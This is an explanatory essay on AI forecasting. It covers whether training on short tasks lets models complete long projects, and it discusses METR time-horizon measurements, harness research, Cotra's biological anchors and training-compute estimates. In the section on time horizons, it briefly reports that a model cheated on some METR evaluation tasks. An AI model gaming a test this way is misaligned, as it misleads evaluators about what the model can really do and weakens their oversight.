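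On the long tasks, however, adding 5% of the long training data raised success only to 11%, and reaching 79% took half of the data. Even 5% of a training set is far more than the few long projects a person completes.

These small models started with no knowledge, while a commercial language model has been trained on millions of accounts of how people plan and carry out long work. It may have learned from those accounts how to connect short steps, in which case practice on short tasks could be enough to make it use what it learned. The small models also learned by copying solutions, so they could not learn how to recover from their own mistakes.

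Copying also works poorly for long tasks when many of the examples are flawed. When the researchers mixed in twice as many flawed styles of solution as good ones, the models could still do some short tasks but failed at nearly all the medium and long ones. Records of real projects are full of detours and mistakes, so a developer who trains a model on them may have the same problem. Having models write out what each action would lead to before choosing it raised success on long tasks by 43 percentage points, which fits the idea that an accurate model of short events can support long plans.

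### Software that splits a long task

Developers can also rely on the "harness", a program that gives the model tools and manages what it sees. Most AI agents run inside one. In many harnesses, the model rereads a growing record of everything it has done, and after hours of work that record may be unlike anything in its training.

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained a model to use a different kind of harness, which keeps the long material outside the model and lets the model write code that passes small pieces to fresh copies of itself. Each copy receives a short, familiar task, and the main model receives only what it needs to combine the results.

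The model was trained on short versions of six tasks and tested on versions 2 to 64 times as long. In one task, it answered questions about collections of short texts, which totalled 32,000 tokens in training and 256,000 in the test. With the harness, performance on the long versions rose along with performance on the short ones. Without it, the model often learned the short versions better but improved less on the long ones. Some of the skill also carried over to new subjects, for example from sorting questions by type to analysing spam.

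With another harness, however, the model learned habits that worked only at the original length, such as writing out long lists by hand or reading a fixed portion of the material. Similarly, a manager can personally approve every purchase in a company of ten people but not in one of a thousand.

These results support the claim that skills learned on short tasks can combine to complete long ones, but the tasks were unusually easy to divide. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, doesn't count such tasks as long in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and views searching a ten-million-word document the same way, because many people could do the work in parallel. It reserves "long" for work such as debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that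 makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

### How long a task current systems can complete

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given success rate. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the professionals took. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

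A model's time horizon is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons have grown quickly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives a doubling time of roughly seven months since 2019, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra, who now works at METR, describes being surprised by the pace. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours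 for the next version, Opus 4.6, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

Later models have largely exceeded the range the test can measure. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks when METR tested it in June 2026. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

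Independent analysts have more confidence in the growth rate of time horizons than in the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could multiply or divide a model's horizon by 2.3. Increasing task length by the same factor also may not always increase difficulty by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly harder for AI systems than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

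### Work that is harder to check

METR chose tasks that a program can score, and long projects rarely come with such a program. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), used longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that METR staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks depend on judgement, but neither necessarily takes long. A model that can't recognise a weak argument in ten minutes will have the same trouble on a two-year project, so the project's length won't be the cause.

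Freelance work is also hard to score automatically. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025, but that score is too old to show what current agents can do. Even a newer score would be weak evidence of how agents do on work whose results take years to appear, because a client can judge a finished design by looking at it.

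Research is closer to what the biologist does. Suppose an agent tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one it hadn't seen, and failed. If it got each experiment's result quickly, slow feedback probably wouldn't explain the failure. It might have lacked a good enough idea, or the judgement to tell which of its ideas were worth testing further.

The comparison would also be a hard test for the agent, because the human method had already succeeded, and many people who look for a better one fail. If the agent did the engineering well and only its ideas were poor, that would fit the transfer view, since engineering is mostly steps the agent can check quickly.

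### Why time horizons don't show how a model learned

AI companies rarely say how long their training tasks are, so a model's 12-hour time horizon doesn't prove that short training tasks are enough. It would be strong evidence of transfer if the model had practised only on ten-minute tasks, but no evidence if it had practised on thousands of 12-hour ones.

At least some developers train on long tasks. *KLong* (2026) describes an openly available agent for work such as reproducing the results of research papers. Its developers first collected thousands of long records of a stronger model at work and cut them into overlapping pieces to train their own model. They then used reinforcement learning with time limits that they lengthened in stages. If the leading companies do something similar on a larger scale, much of the growth in time horizons could come from training on longer tasks.

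A time horizon also differs from the effective horizon length, H, in Cotra's formula. Suppose two developers each train a model to write programs that take people 12 hours. One runs tests every few minutes and rewards the model for each test it passes. The other gives a single reward when the program is finished. Both models might reach a time horizon of 12 hours, but H would be far shorter for the first, because its developer could tell within minutes whether a change to the model had helped, while the second developer would have to wait for a complete program.

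The 12-hour figure also measures how long the work takes people. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, partly because they can write a program in one go and need to look up less. The people in METR's tests also had little background knowledge of the project, so an experienced employee might have taken much less time.

Length is also hard to separate from difficulty. A task may take people 12 hours because it has many easy steps or because it has one very hard one. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the two separately, using artificial logic problems. Doubling the number of steps in a proof doubled the training a model needed when the rules were simple, but multiplied it by six when the rules were richer.

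Counting an agent's steps doesn't solve the problem, because a confused agent takes more of them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty steps into one of eighty. It also describes a 22-minute run that was long by step count, with 98 actions, but whose outcome depended on the only two that changed anything outside the agent. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person.

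Finally, much of a gain in time horizon may come from the harness, the software surrounding the model. Better software could let a model do longer tasks without learning anything new. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, finds that agents increasingly depend on this software to manage their work and recover from mistakes, and that researchers have trouble separating its contribution from the model's.

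### Why agents fail at long tasks

The simplest explanation is that small errors add up. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for this case. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is

H_s = ln(s) / ln(p)

H_s is the number of steps a model can complete with success rate s, and is unrelated to Cotra's H. At a success rate of 50%, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time can complete about 69 steps, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time can complete about 693. On this account, a model doesn't need to be trained on long tasks, because training on short ones makes it more accurate, and a small gain in accuracy lets it complete much longer tasks.

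Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant as a task goes on, using a task that needs no planning and no outside knowledge. They gave models a list that paired words with numbers. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model from 2025, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its accuracy fell as it went along, and within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes.

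To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns that the model could see. When they made every earlier answer correct, the model was still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so a long record by itself reduces accuracy somewhat. The more mistakes they inserted, the less accurate the model became. They suggest that a model trained to predict likely text tends to continue a record full of errors with more errors. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason before they answer did not. The best of these in 2025, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

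Models may also lack a skill that only long tasks exercise. The chained school problems and the invented crafts both suggest this, and Kokotajlo expected it of models with little practice at long work. One such skill is knowing when to stop. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents trained on records of different lengths, from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Those trained on the longest records were best at recovering from trouble, but on easy tasks they kept working after they had a good answer and sometimes broke it. On one task with a text editor, the agent trained on 8,000-token records succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts. The one trained on 16,000-token records succeeded in 3 of 8 and took nearly twice as many rounds of work per attempt. Eight attempts are too few to prove much, but the failures resemble those of a biologist who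 has learned to persist but not yet when to give up.

These explanations lead to different predictions about what would help.

| Explanation of failure | What should help most |
|---|---|
| Small errors add up | More accurate short steps, and better checking |
| Long or error-filled records cause new errors | A fresh start from a short, corrected summary |
| The model lacks skills that only long tasks exercise | Some practice at long tasks |
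| Long training tasks provide too little usable feedback | Subgoals, or tasks that grow longer in stages |
| The work requires judgement that the model lacks at any length | Better examples and feedback from people who know the outcomes |

More than one of them is probably true. *The Horizon Gap* concludes that no theory yet predicts how performance falls as tasks get longer.

An experiment could distinguish between most of these explanations. Researchers would take three copies of one pre-trained model and give each the same amount of further training on the same kind of software project. The first copy would practise only on projects that take people up to an hour. The second would spend 5% of its training on ten-hour projects and the third would spend 50%, with the rest on the shorter projects. The researchers would then use the same harness to test all three copies on new projects of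 one hour, ten hours and a hundred hours.

The experiment would need two versions of each test project. In one, any mistake would show up soon after the model made it. In the other, a choice in the first hour would determine whether the finished program worked, just as the biologist's order of mice determined whether her results meant anything. If the first copy did about as well as the others on both versions, that would be strong evidence for the transfer view. If it failed only where early choices mattered, and the second copy succeeded there, then a little practice on long tasks teaches something that short tasks can't. If only the third copy succeeded, models need a lot of practice on long tasks.

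Further tests could show why a copy had failed. The researchers would replace the model's record with a short, accurate summary halfway through some projects. If the model's performance recovered, the record had been the problem. In other projects, an expert would make the early choices. If those projects then succeeded, the model had lacked judgement, and the researchers could check whether it also made poor choices in one-hour projects that people find equally difficult.

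The hundred-hour projects would be expensive to build but fairly cheap to run, because no copy would train on them. With a few hundred projects per copy, the researchers could detect a difference of about ten percentage points. They would still have to extrapolate to a working year, which is twenty times as long as the longest test.

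## What each view implies for training compute

Suppose an experiment like that found that a model learns to finish long projects only if 5% of its data points come from full-length projects. For ten-hour projects, the average horizon would then be at least half an hour. For year-long projects, it would be 18 days, and training would take nearly 900 times as much compute. But if the model had to spend only 5% of its compute on full-length projects, they would add about 5% to the total, regardless of their length. The compute required therefore depends on how many long episodes a model needs, and the rival explanations of human competence suggest very different numbers.

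### Averaging long and short episodes

When a training run mixes short and long episodes, H in Cotra's formula is their average length. For the simulated creature that must learn to keep going left, adding one 10,000-step data point for every 10,000 one-step ones doubles the average from one step to about two. With far fewer long data points, the average stays close to one step. People who think predicting text will account for nearly all training compute expect real runs to have similarly few long ones.

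Cotra at first leaned toward expecting that a fixed share of the data points would have to be long, mainly so that the model could learn how to learn. Even a small share of year-long data points would then dominate the average length. If a developer spread the data points evenly over ten lengths, from one second to a billion seconds (32 years), the average would be 3.5 years, because the longest tenth would outweigh all the others. After discussing the question with other people, Cotra became very uncertain which view was right.

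She also built a simple model of partial transfer. A fraction q of the data points have the shortest length. Each length after that is ten times the one before and accounts for a fraction q of the remaining data points, except the longest, a billion seconds, which accounts for all the rest. The better skills carry over from one length to the next, the higher q should be. The average horizon is 4.4 years when q is 0.2 and 15 minutes when q is 0.8.

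The average is this sensitive to q because each length is ten times the one before. Short episodes account for most of the compute if q is above 0.9, because the number of data points then falls faster than their length rises, while the longest episodes account for most of it if q is below 0.9. At a q of 0.8, only one data point in two million lasts 32 years, but these data points still contribute more than half of the average.

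The table shows the training compute that these averages imply. Cotra's central model uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, and her medians for the three horizon classes imply between 3 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁴ data points. At a round figure of 10¹⁴ data points, training takes 10³⁰ FLOP for each second of average horizon.

| Mix of data points | Average horizon | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| All last one second | 1 second | 10³⁰ |
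| Partial transfer, q = 0.9 | 9 seconds | 9 × 10³⁰ |
| Partial transfer, q = 0.8 | 15 minutes | 9 × 10³² |
| 1% last a year | 3.7 days | 3 × 10³⁵ |
| Partial transfer, q = 0.5 | 25 days | 2 × 10³⁶ |
| 10% last a year | 37 days | 3 × 10³⁶ |
| Spread evenly over ten lengths | 3.5 years | 10³⁸ |
| Partial transfer, q = 0.2 | 4.4 years | 10³⁸ |

Nobody seems to have measured q for a real model. Results from the small models that Men and colleagues trained on invented crafts suggest a low value, since those models did well on long tasks only after training on half of the long examples. But they started with no knowledge, so a language model might need far fewer long examples.

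### A person's average horizon

The same arithmetic works for a person. Suppose someone learns one thing from every second of 32 years, which is about a billion seconds, and one more thing from each of thirty year-long projects. The average is

(10⁹ × 1 + 30 × 3.2 × 10⁷) / (10⁹ + 30) ≈ 2 seconds

This is close to Kokotajlo's guess that people have an average horizon of about a second. The thirty projects double the average, because thirty years of projects take about as long as all the other learning.

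But the result depends on people learning something every second. If a useful lesson comes once a minute, the average is about two minutes. If it comes once an hour, the average is about two hours, which is in Cotra's medium class. So the small number of finished projects shows only that the projects add little to the compute needed for the person's other learning. It doesn't show that the person's horizon is short.

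Shah's objection that a horizon belongs to a task, not a learner, is another reason for caution. He pointed out that forecasters would want to predict a later date for a model that can work as a personal assistant than for one that can write summaries, even if both started with the same training on text. H is the only number in the formula that could account for the difference. If H describes the task, a network trained by gradient descent may need many more attempts at the long task itself, even after a mix of experience that would be enough for a person.

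A person in this example has a billion data points and Cotra's model has about 10¹⁴, so keeping the human proportion of long projects to data would turn thirty projects into about three million. The number might be much lower. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives a crude estimate that a person would need 50 to 500 hours of play at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2 to match a very large network after five billion steps of practice. That would make the person 100 to 1,000 times as efficient as the network. At that ratio, thirty projects become 3,000 to 30,000.

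None of these numbers changes the compute estimate much. A year-long episode takes about 3 × 10²³ FLOP at Cotra's central value, so three million of them require about 10³⁰ FLOP, a tenth of her median for short horizons. Adding about thirty million episodes would double that median. So even if a machine needed a million times as many long projects as a person, training would take only about twice as much compute as the short-horizon estimate.

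Long episodes also take a long time to run. If a model writes 100 tokens a second and three tokens count as one subjective second, a subjective year takes 11 days. The developer can run millions of episodes in parallel, but the model can't learn from a batch's outcomes until the batch finishes, so a thousand rounds of year-long episodes would take thirty years. Cotra expected long-horizon training to work only if the model could take thousands of steps a second.

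### The cost of each view

To compare the views, it helps to write the short and long data points separately in the formula:

training FLOP = F × (N × h + M × L)

- F is the compute per subjective second, as before.
- N is the number of short data points and h is their average length.
- M is the number of long episodes and L is their length.

The views differ mainly about M. Some of Cotra's other anchors skip this calculation and estimate the total directly from biology.

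| View | Basis of the estimate | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Long projects draw on short skills | Short horizon | about 10³¹ |
| Experts learn from much more than final outcomes | Short horizon, plus the cost of records | about 10³¹ |
| Experts are less competent than they seem | Short horizon, to match people | 10³¹ or less |
| Evolution made people efficient learners | Lifetime anchor | 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ |
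| | Genome anchor | about 3 × 10³³ |
| | Long horizon | about 10³⁸ |
| | Evolution anchor | about 10⁴¹ |

If the transfer view is right, training compute stays near 10³¹ FLOP for any M up to a few million. This doesn't require skills to transfer from tasks as short as one second. Suppose they transfer to year-long projects only from assignments of at least three weeks, or 120 working hours. One such assignment takes about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, so 10³¹ FLOP would be enough for more than two billion of them.

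#### Three biological totals

The view that evolution gave humans much of their ability to become competent at long projects after only a few is compatible with estimates of training compute 14 orders of magnitude apart, because it doesn't specify how a developer would reproduce what evolution achieved.

The lowest estimate assumes that developers can find a learning method nearly as good as the brain's. Cotra multiplies 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain by a billion seconds, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP for growing up. She then multiplies this by 1,000, for a median of 10²⁷, because existing models needed far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime, babies may be born with useful expectations about faces or language, and manufactured things tend to cost thousands of times as much to make as their natural counterparts. She raises the median to about 10²⁸ because companies could already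 have afforded the cheapest runs in this range, and would probably have tried them if they were enough to produce a transformative model. She gives this estimate, which she calls the lifetime anchor, a weight of only 5%.

The genome anchor uses the genome's size in bytes, 7.5 × 10⁸, as the number of parameters that long episodes have to set. Cotra used horizons of one to 32 years, with a middle value of about 1.7 × 10⁸ seconds. At two or three episodes per parameter, the long part of the formula comes to about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, her median. She doubted that researchers could soon design a network with so few parameters, because each parameter would have to take part in more than ten million operations per second, compared with at most about a thousand in ordinary networks. She thought the anchor was more plausible as a guess at how many long episodes an ordinary network needs, and gave it 10%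 weight.

The highest estimate assumes that developers must repeat evolution's whole search. Animals have had neurons for roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra guesses that about 10²¹ of our ancestors and their relatives were alive at any moment, and that the average one had a brain like a nematode worm's, which performs about 10⁴ FLOP per second. Multiplying these three numbers gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

This estimate is probably far too high. By the same count, AlphaStar's entire training run used less compute than one second of evolution, so it should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. A developer can also use smaller populations than nature did and test directly for the ability that matters. Cotra assigned a 10% probability to the evolution anchor and another 10% to the possibility that even this much compute would not be enough.

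#### Paying for other people's experience

If experts learn mostly from other people's outcomes, a developer can train on written records of projects at the cost of short-horizon training. Somebody has to finish those projects first, and although old ones are already paid for, new ones could be expensive. In 2022, Cotra corrected her estimate of the 2020 hardware price to nearly 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. At that price, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $100 million, the same as a thousand year-long projects each done by one person paid $100,000. A run of 10³¹ FLOP would cost about $10 trillion, so the cost of the records would hardly matter.

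The sceptical view lowers the standard that a model has to meet. If executives and scientists learn little from the final outcomes of their projects, a model can match them without learning from such outcomes either, so M can be zero. This argument applies only to matching people, so a developer who wants a model to choose research questions much better than people do may still have to train it on long episodes or find another source of that judgement.

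### Whether cost rises in proportion to the horizon

All these estimates assume that training with a horizon a thousand times as long requires a thousand times as much compute. Hilton and colleagues tested this in a simple case. They used reinforcement learning to train small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with a reward immediately after each correct answer. They then changed the learning method so that it also credited each reward to earlier answers, over horizons of up to 256 steps. The earlier answers were unrelated to the current digit, so a longer horizon only added noise.

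The researchers worked out in advance what should happen. Part of the noise in each update comes from the task itself, and part comes from giving credit to the wrong answers. Only the second part grows with the horizon, and a developer can cancel extra noise by averaging over proportionally more samples. The number of samples needed to reach a given level of skill should therefore be

samples = a + b × h

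where h is the horizon, and a and b are constants that depend on the task, the size of the network and the level of skill. When Hilton and colleagues measured how much practice the networks needed to get 99% of digits right, the results followed this rule closely. The fit was worse for short horizons and large networks.

Because of the constant a, training compute could grow much less with the horizon than Cotra's formula predicts. Suppose a equals the horizon-dependent part at a horizon of one hour. Lengthening the horizon from 32 seconds to a year would then multiply compute by about 8,700, compared with a million under Cotra's formula. Hilton and colleagues don't know whether a is ever small enough to ignore in realistic tasks.

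Their digit task was also much easier to learn from than a long project. The reward came at once, the network's answers didn't affect which digit came next, and the network never had to explore. In a real project, feedback may be so rare that a beginner never sees a success, so long horizons could require more training than the formula implies. Hilton and colleagues also found that a network of a given size needs about 2,000 times as much training on Dota as on the digits with a one-step horizon. They think longer horizons could explain part of this gap, though the tasks differ in many other ways. They also suspect that the horizon grows during training, as the network masters skills with quick feedback and moves on to skills with slower feedback.

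One theoretical result seems at first to contradict the formula. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) proves that, in problems small enough for a learner to list every possible situation and action, the number of episodes needed grows only with a power of the logarithm of their length. Other researchers had conjectured that it must grow at least as fast as some power of the length itself. The paper's method reuses what the learner saw in earlier episodes to simulate how other strategies would have turned out.

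If episodes go from a thousand steps to a million, the upper limit on how many the learner needs rises at most about eightfold. But each episode is also a thousand times as long, so if the learner needs at least as many episodes as before, its total experience rises at least a thousandfold. The result therefore fits Cotra's assumption fairly well, because her formula also multiplies the number of data points by their length. It would help a developer only where long episodes take little compute to run and the number of outcomes limits learning.

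The proof is also hard to apply to real projects. Its limit on the number of episodes grows with roughly the fifth power of the number of possible situations, so a problem with ten times as many situations could need 100,000 times as many episodes. A two-year research project has far too many situations to list.

Later research has not produced a general rule for how training compute grows with task length. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, notes that the noise in training depends on how the model's actions are related and on which attempts it makes, so no multiplier based on length alone fits every case. It also describes agents that got feedback only at the end of an episode and settled into repeating safe behaviour. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning still lacks principles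 like those developers use to predict the results of larger pre-training runs. Cotra's assumption that training compute rises in proportion to the horizon therefore remains untested on anything like a year-long task.

### How forecasters revised the estimate

Cotra moved towards short horizons in 2022, when she brought her median date for transformative AI forward from about 2050 to about 2040. She did so because she had changed her mind about what the first transformative systems would need to do, not because she had seen much evidence that developers could train efficient learners with less compute than she had thought.

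In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do nearly all of a scientist's work, including learning new fields. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could then help build better ones. A model that did AI research could stick to tasks similar to those it had practised. Programmers produce huge amounts of code for it to learn from, and finished code shows most of the reasoning behind it, whereas a biology paper omits much of the thinking and many of the failed experiments. She still expected AI systems to become efficient learners eventually, but only after less efficient ones had sped up the research.

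This change doesn't depend on the counting argument. Someone could believe that scientists need a special ability to learn over years, and still agree with Cotra that a model could speed up AI research without that ability. Some readers doubted the new standard for other reasons. One objected that AI researchers are often short of computing power for experiments, so automating their labour might not speed up progress much.

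Cotra also added a possibility called GPT-N, in which developers scale up a language model until it is about as large as the brain. Its horizon would be about one second, compared with a median of 32 seconds in her original short class, so training it would take about a thirtieth as much compute. After training the model to predict text, the developers could still use reinforcement learning, as long as that needed far less data. Shah and Kokotajlo had discussed this kind of training run.

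#### Why the date moved more than the horizon

In his 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander blames the forecast's late date mainly on Cotra's underestimate of growth in effective compute. She expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. This was largely because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, while she had expected an improvement of about 30%. When John Crox put the newer growth figures into a successor to Cotra's model, the resulting date for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly what people can, was 2030.

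Alexander concludes that the choice of horizon hardly matters. The most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, is close to the average of all the anchors, so removing the rest barely changes the forecast. Faster growth also shortens the time needed to cross any fixed difference in compute. Seven orders of magnitude take about 12.6 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and about 6.8 years at 10.7-fold. An error of seven years is small in a forecast for 2050, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding in 2026 whether to expect transformative AI in 2028 or 2035. The gap would be wider if spending on compute grew more slowly.

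METR's results measure a finished model's time horizon, which is different from the effective horizon length of its training. The review confuses the two when it argues that the shortest anchor is ruled out because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours. A model could learn almost entirely from one-second predictions and then work for hours, and its success would be evidence for the shortest anchor.

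The AI Futures team now extrapolates METR's time horizons, instead of using the brain as a guide, to estimate how much compute is needed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) estimates how much effective compute it will take to reach the horizon at which AI could do all of a company's coding. With median settings, the model predicts a superhuman coder in 2032. The team's previous model gave 2027 or 2028, and most of the change comes from how they model the automation of AI research.

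This approach doesn't require guessing H, but the forecasters face a similar uncertainty in choosing what time horizon would be long enough and whether each doubling will be harder or easier than the last. They think the trend should eventually curve upwards, because a system that beats people at tasks of every length would have an unlimited time horizon. If people need only a few long projects because skills carry over easily beyond a certain length, doublings should get easier at that point. If long projects need something that short ones can't teach, doublings may get harder before they get easier. One of the forecasters names efficient learning from data and learning on the job as the two most plausible limits of current methods, and doesn't know whether current methods are close to the human level at either.

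### The compute behind current models

Actual training runs provide a rough check on these views. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on social media that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). He said these included some models that were more capable than any earlier model. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply points out that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

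Cotra's estimates assume the algorithms of 2020, so a fair comparison must adjust for progress since then. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for six years, 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020. That is above her median for the lifetime anchor but less than a hundredth of her median for short horizons. If efficiency rose sixfold each year, the equivalent is about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, or half of the short-horizon median.

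These models can do work that takes people many hours, so work of that length evidently requires far less than the 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP of Cotra's medium class. But none of them has made the world economy grow ten times as fast, so they don't show how much compute a transformative model needs. Their total training compute also doesn't directly show how long the training episodes were. Anthropic has published how well its models predict text after pre-training, but its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model would practise long tasks.

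The total does limit the average horizon, though, when combined with Cotra's scaling rule. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, so this example assumes a model with 500 billion parameters that uses 10¹² FLOP per token. If three tokens make one subjective second, and training takes three times as much compute as running the model, each subjective second of training uses about 10¹³ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then contains 10¹³ subjective seconds, or about 300,000 years. By Cotra's rule, a model of this size needs 1,700 × (5 × 10¹¹)^0.8, or about 4 × 10¹², data points. Dividing the subjective seconds by the data points gives a maximum average horizon of about 2.5 seconds.

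That is close to the two-second average for a person, though a different guess about the model's size would change it. It would also allow much practice on long projects. If Cotra's rule overstates how much data the model needs, half of the run could consist of 150,000 year-long episodes. Even if the rule is correct and every short data point lasts one second, more than half of the run would still be available for long episodes. The published compute total would be the same whether a developer used the compute this way or used none of it on long projects.
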